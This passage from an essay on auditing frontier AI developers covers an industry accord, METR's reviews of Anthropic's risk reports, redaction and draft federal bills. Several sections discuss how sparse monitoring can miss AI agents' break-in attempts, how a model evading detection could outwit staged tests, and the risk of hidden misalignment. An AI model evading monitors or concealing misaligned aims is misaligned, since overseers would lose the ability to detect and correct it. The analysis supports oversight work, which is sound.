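In February 2027, an auditor could say whether the new controls look well designed, but would have to wait until August to say whether they had worked over six months, a common period for a SOC 2 report.

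### What the signatories left open

Desai, Schellman's chief executive, complains that the accord leaves auditors' qualifications and independence undefined, and describes how an audit could go wrong without anyone lying. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree with the auditor on a narrow scope, and customers would then mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. If the auditor found a serious security flaw, the developer might press for a narrower scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties before work begins, and an independent review of their work.

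Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. The criticism is still correct, as anyone can check by reading the accord. But it doesn't mention perhaps the largest gap for outsiders, which is the lack of publication. The four commitments require the auditor's findings to go to a board committee but don't mention the public, so a company could keep all four and tell its customers only that an audit took place.

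The signatories argue that companies can earn public confidence by acting now. At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed the need to assure people that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Huang telling the meeting that "safety is how trust is earned" and Amodei calling the pact only "a start". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

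Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies went from a vague promise to a hiring deadline in about two months, and Congress rarely moves that fast. The regular meetings could also produce the missing definitions. But the companies would then write the rules for their own auditors, and any of them could leave without penalty.

### Following a safety policy and having a safe model

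Officials have described the auditors' task in two ways. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". In December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do either job well without doing the other.

Suppose a developer's policy is to run 500 attacks on each new model and delay the release if more than five succeed. An auditor reads the test records and confirms that the developer ran all 500, that three succeeded, and that the policy therefore allowed the release. This shows that the developer followed its policy, but not whether the model is safe, which depends on how good the attacks were and why the limit is five rather than zero. Similarly, the vendor followed its approval process for version 4.3 of the billing agent, which still got a fifth of its answers wrong.

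The phrase "as intended" widens the gap, because the developer decides what its monitoring is intended to do. Suppose a developer's monitoring software reads a random 1% of the tasks its AI agents carry out, and in one month the agents try to break into an outside system 20 times. There is about an 82% chance that the software will miss all 20 attempts. An auditor who confirms that it read 1% of the tasks, as designed, can still truthfully report that the monitoring operated as intended.

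A more ambitious auditor could stage incidents and see how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 45 of 60 staged break-ins, its estimated detection rate for incidents like these is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. This is much better evidence than a description of the software. However, the auditor has to guess what a real incident would look like, and a model trying to avoid detection might do something the auditor hadn't thought of.

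Checking compliance with a policy is also limited because the developer can rewrite the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several changes to the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since the previous report. They include new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that could help develop chemical or biological weapons. Companies have good reasons to revise such thresholds as they learn more, but an auditor who only compares conduct with the current policy can't tell readers whether the policy has become stricter or laxer.

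### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims. Its reviews are probably the best indication so far of what an audit of such models can establish.

The August risk report covers three threats in 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models it had in July. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a stronger claim Anthropic had made about earlier models, that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though not negligible.

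Anthropic supports the newer claim with a chain of eight smaller ones. For example, it argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did have this flaw, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies heavily on the flaw being absent, which is hard for an outsider to confirm.

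Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In accountants' terms, Anthropic did the measuring and METR examined the result. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

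METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But it described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and METR concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all 186 pages of the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

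### Why METR agreed with a claim it couldn't confirm

Someone can reasonably accept a conclusion as their best guess and still call the evidence for it inadequate, because ruling out the alternatives requires stronger evidence. In the leak test on the billing agent, for example, 3,000 conversations without a leak made a leak rate of zero quite plausible but couldn't exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000.

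METR also had a reason to agree that depended little on the disputed evidence. A model can fail to cause a catastrophe because it lacks the ability, doesn't try, or is stopped. METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on their training or Anthropic's safeguards.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best guess is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 in 2,000. If the evidence is so poor that the chance of misalignment could be as high as 50%, the combined risk could reach 1 in 200, which is ten times higher but may still count as low.

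| | Chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | Risk if 5% likely to be misaligned | Risk if 50% likely to be misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| A much abler model | 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4 |

The poor evidence about misalignment matters much more with the more capable model. METR's agreement therefore applies to the July models and can't be assumed to cover their successors, even if Anthropic trains and monitors them in the same way.

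METR's doubt about the methods is a separate problem. Suppose an assessment method gives a "low risk" result for 90% of safe models but also for 70% of dangerous ones. A reader who was 80% sure that a model was safe before seeing this result should be about 84% sure afterwards. The result is weak evidence of safety, and most of the reader's confidence comes from what they believed before seeing it.

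An accountant with the same evidence probably couldn't have signed a clean reasonable-assurance opinion, since the profession's standards require enough evidence to support one. METR's format is more informative, because readers get both its estimate and its reasons for doubt. It is also easier to misuse, because a developer could truthfully quote "METR agrees that the risk is low" in its marketing and leave out those reasons.

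### What redaction did to the November assessment

METR had much better access for its next study, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it the private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's main estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

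METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. This is a reasonable justification, and arguably a safety one too, since showing every rival how to speed up its research would do harm.

Readers still lose a lot through redaction here. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Redacting clear evidence would only have prevented double-checking, but another expert might have reached a different conclusion from this evidence, and no expert outside the two organisations can now try. A finding's conditions can also get lost when it is reported without its evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI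 development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, but left out that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The accord's auditors could ask for the same right in their contracts, so that a board committee or a customer would at least know how much of a report they had to take on trust.

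On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk in Anthropic's own policy. METR was fairly comfortable about safety but less so about the policy, the reverse of what happened with version 4.3 of the billing agent.

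Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, and the threshold allows either. That makes the threshold hard to audit, because an outsider can check a measured speed-up against records but has to judge whether a company's expectations are reasonable. Companies that want auditors to confirm that they follow their policies would do well to write thresholds that don't depend on forecasts.

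Redaction isn't always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk of AI agents inside these companies starting to operate outside their control. Except where the report notes otherwise, the published version left out nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because rivals can gain more from learning how a company speeds up its research than from learning how it watches its agents. If so, auditors of the accord's controls may be able to publish more than METR could in November.

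An auditor can also publish successive versions of its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, each with an appendix explaining the differences, because Anthropic was about to change the report. Audits are meant to encourage developers to correct their claims, but readers who see only the final report may never learn what was wrong with the earlier one.

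### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

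Anthropic started this arrangement in October. It gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and waived any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could still redact parts of the analysis, as the November assessment shows. A company that can remove most of a report's best evidence has considerable influence over how convincing the report is, even if it can't block publication.

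Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from such work under accountants' rules.

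Gyges wrote this before METR published its October and November findings, which were unflattering to Anthropic. The findings suggest that METR's staff can criticise people they know socially, but don't rebut the point about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and a supervisor who finds something alarming can call on the state to act. METR can publish its findings and can leave, but Anthropic decides what happens to the model.

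The usual remedies for the risk that payment poses don't work as well for friendship. The Gujarat experiment reduced false reports by changing who chose and paid the auditors, but assigning auditors at random would achieve little if all the qualified people work in the same building. Training more evaluators outside this small community would probably help more than a stricter rule for the existing few.

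### Grading an audit by its depth

An "audit" of a frontier AI developer can mean that outsiders read one document or that they spent months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make the difference clear. The lowest level covers particular systems over a limited time, and the highest requires continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

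METR's work differs in much the same way, even over a few months:

| METR's work | What it saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Main limit for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review of the misalignment claim | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | METR relied on Anthropic's own account |
| November assessment of research acceleration | Extensive internal data | Redaction, used heavily | Most of the best evidence is secret |

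The deeper audit was harder for outsiders to check. This may be a general problem, since the deeper an auditor goes, the more of what it finds will be confidential. A grade for depth should therefore come with a second grade for how much of the evidence the public can see. A single grade would not show whether a company had traded one for the other.

A grade would also let the board committees under the accord specify what they were buying. If a developer told its auditor to assume that everyone at the company was honest, the audit could catch broken monitoring software and forgotten tests, but not a team that deleted bad results before the auditor arrived. To catch that, the auditor would need to copy records as the company creates them, much as accountants compare a company's ledger with statements obtained directly from its bank.

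### Proposals to put the checks into law

Two proposals in Washington would go further than a moral commitment, though neither is law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, includes a part on independent verification. The other proposal is a bill written by Anthropic, which would have to obey the rules itself. Anthropic circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

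Any such law has to specify whom it covers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) defines AI to include any system that can learn from experience and improve when it receives data. That definition covers the billing agent and probably an email spam filter. A duty to hire frontier auditors would need a much narrower trigger, such as the cost of training a model or the dangerous abilities it shows in tests.

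Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would leave much of the gap that Desai found in the accord, because a developer could satisfy the law by choosing an evaluator whose competence no official had checked. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, propose licensed private regulators.

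There is a reasonable case against licences for now. Few people can do this work, and experts don't yet agree on how to do it. A licensing office that opened next year might reject a capable research group for lacking the paperwork of an accounting firm. A register open to anyone would be a sensible halfway step. Members would have to disclose their income from developers and their staff's ties to those developers, and file every report with the government. Officials could start refusing licences once they had a tested way to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

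The bill is also weak on what happens after an unfavourable report. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The most worrying finding in METR's October review was that the evidence was inadequate, which falls far short of showing such a risk. For some years, evaluators seem likely to report mostly that they can't confirm a model is safe, and such reports would almost never meet the bill's test.

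Reversing the burden of proof, so that developers had to prove safety before release, might mean that no advanced model could pass, if a risk report like Anthropic's is far from adequate. Some people would welcome that result, but it would be a ban, and Congress should debate it as one. A law could also attach smaller consequences to an inconclusive audit, such as requiring the developer to publish the finding, give the evaluators more access and limit the model to selected customers until the evaluators had finished.

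The two texts would also have to fit with state laws. Anthropic's bill would override some of them, though the company has conceded that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the bill, a variation on the Frontier Act, as stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others. Because the bill would displace so much state law, Mowshowitz doubts that passing it would be better than passing nothing. OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, instead calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws as national rules.
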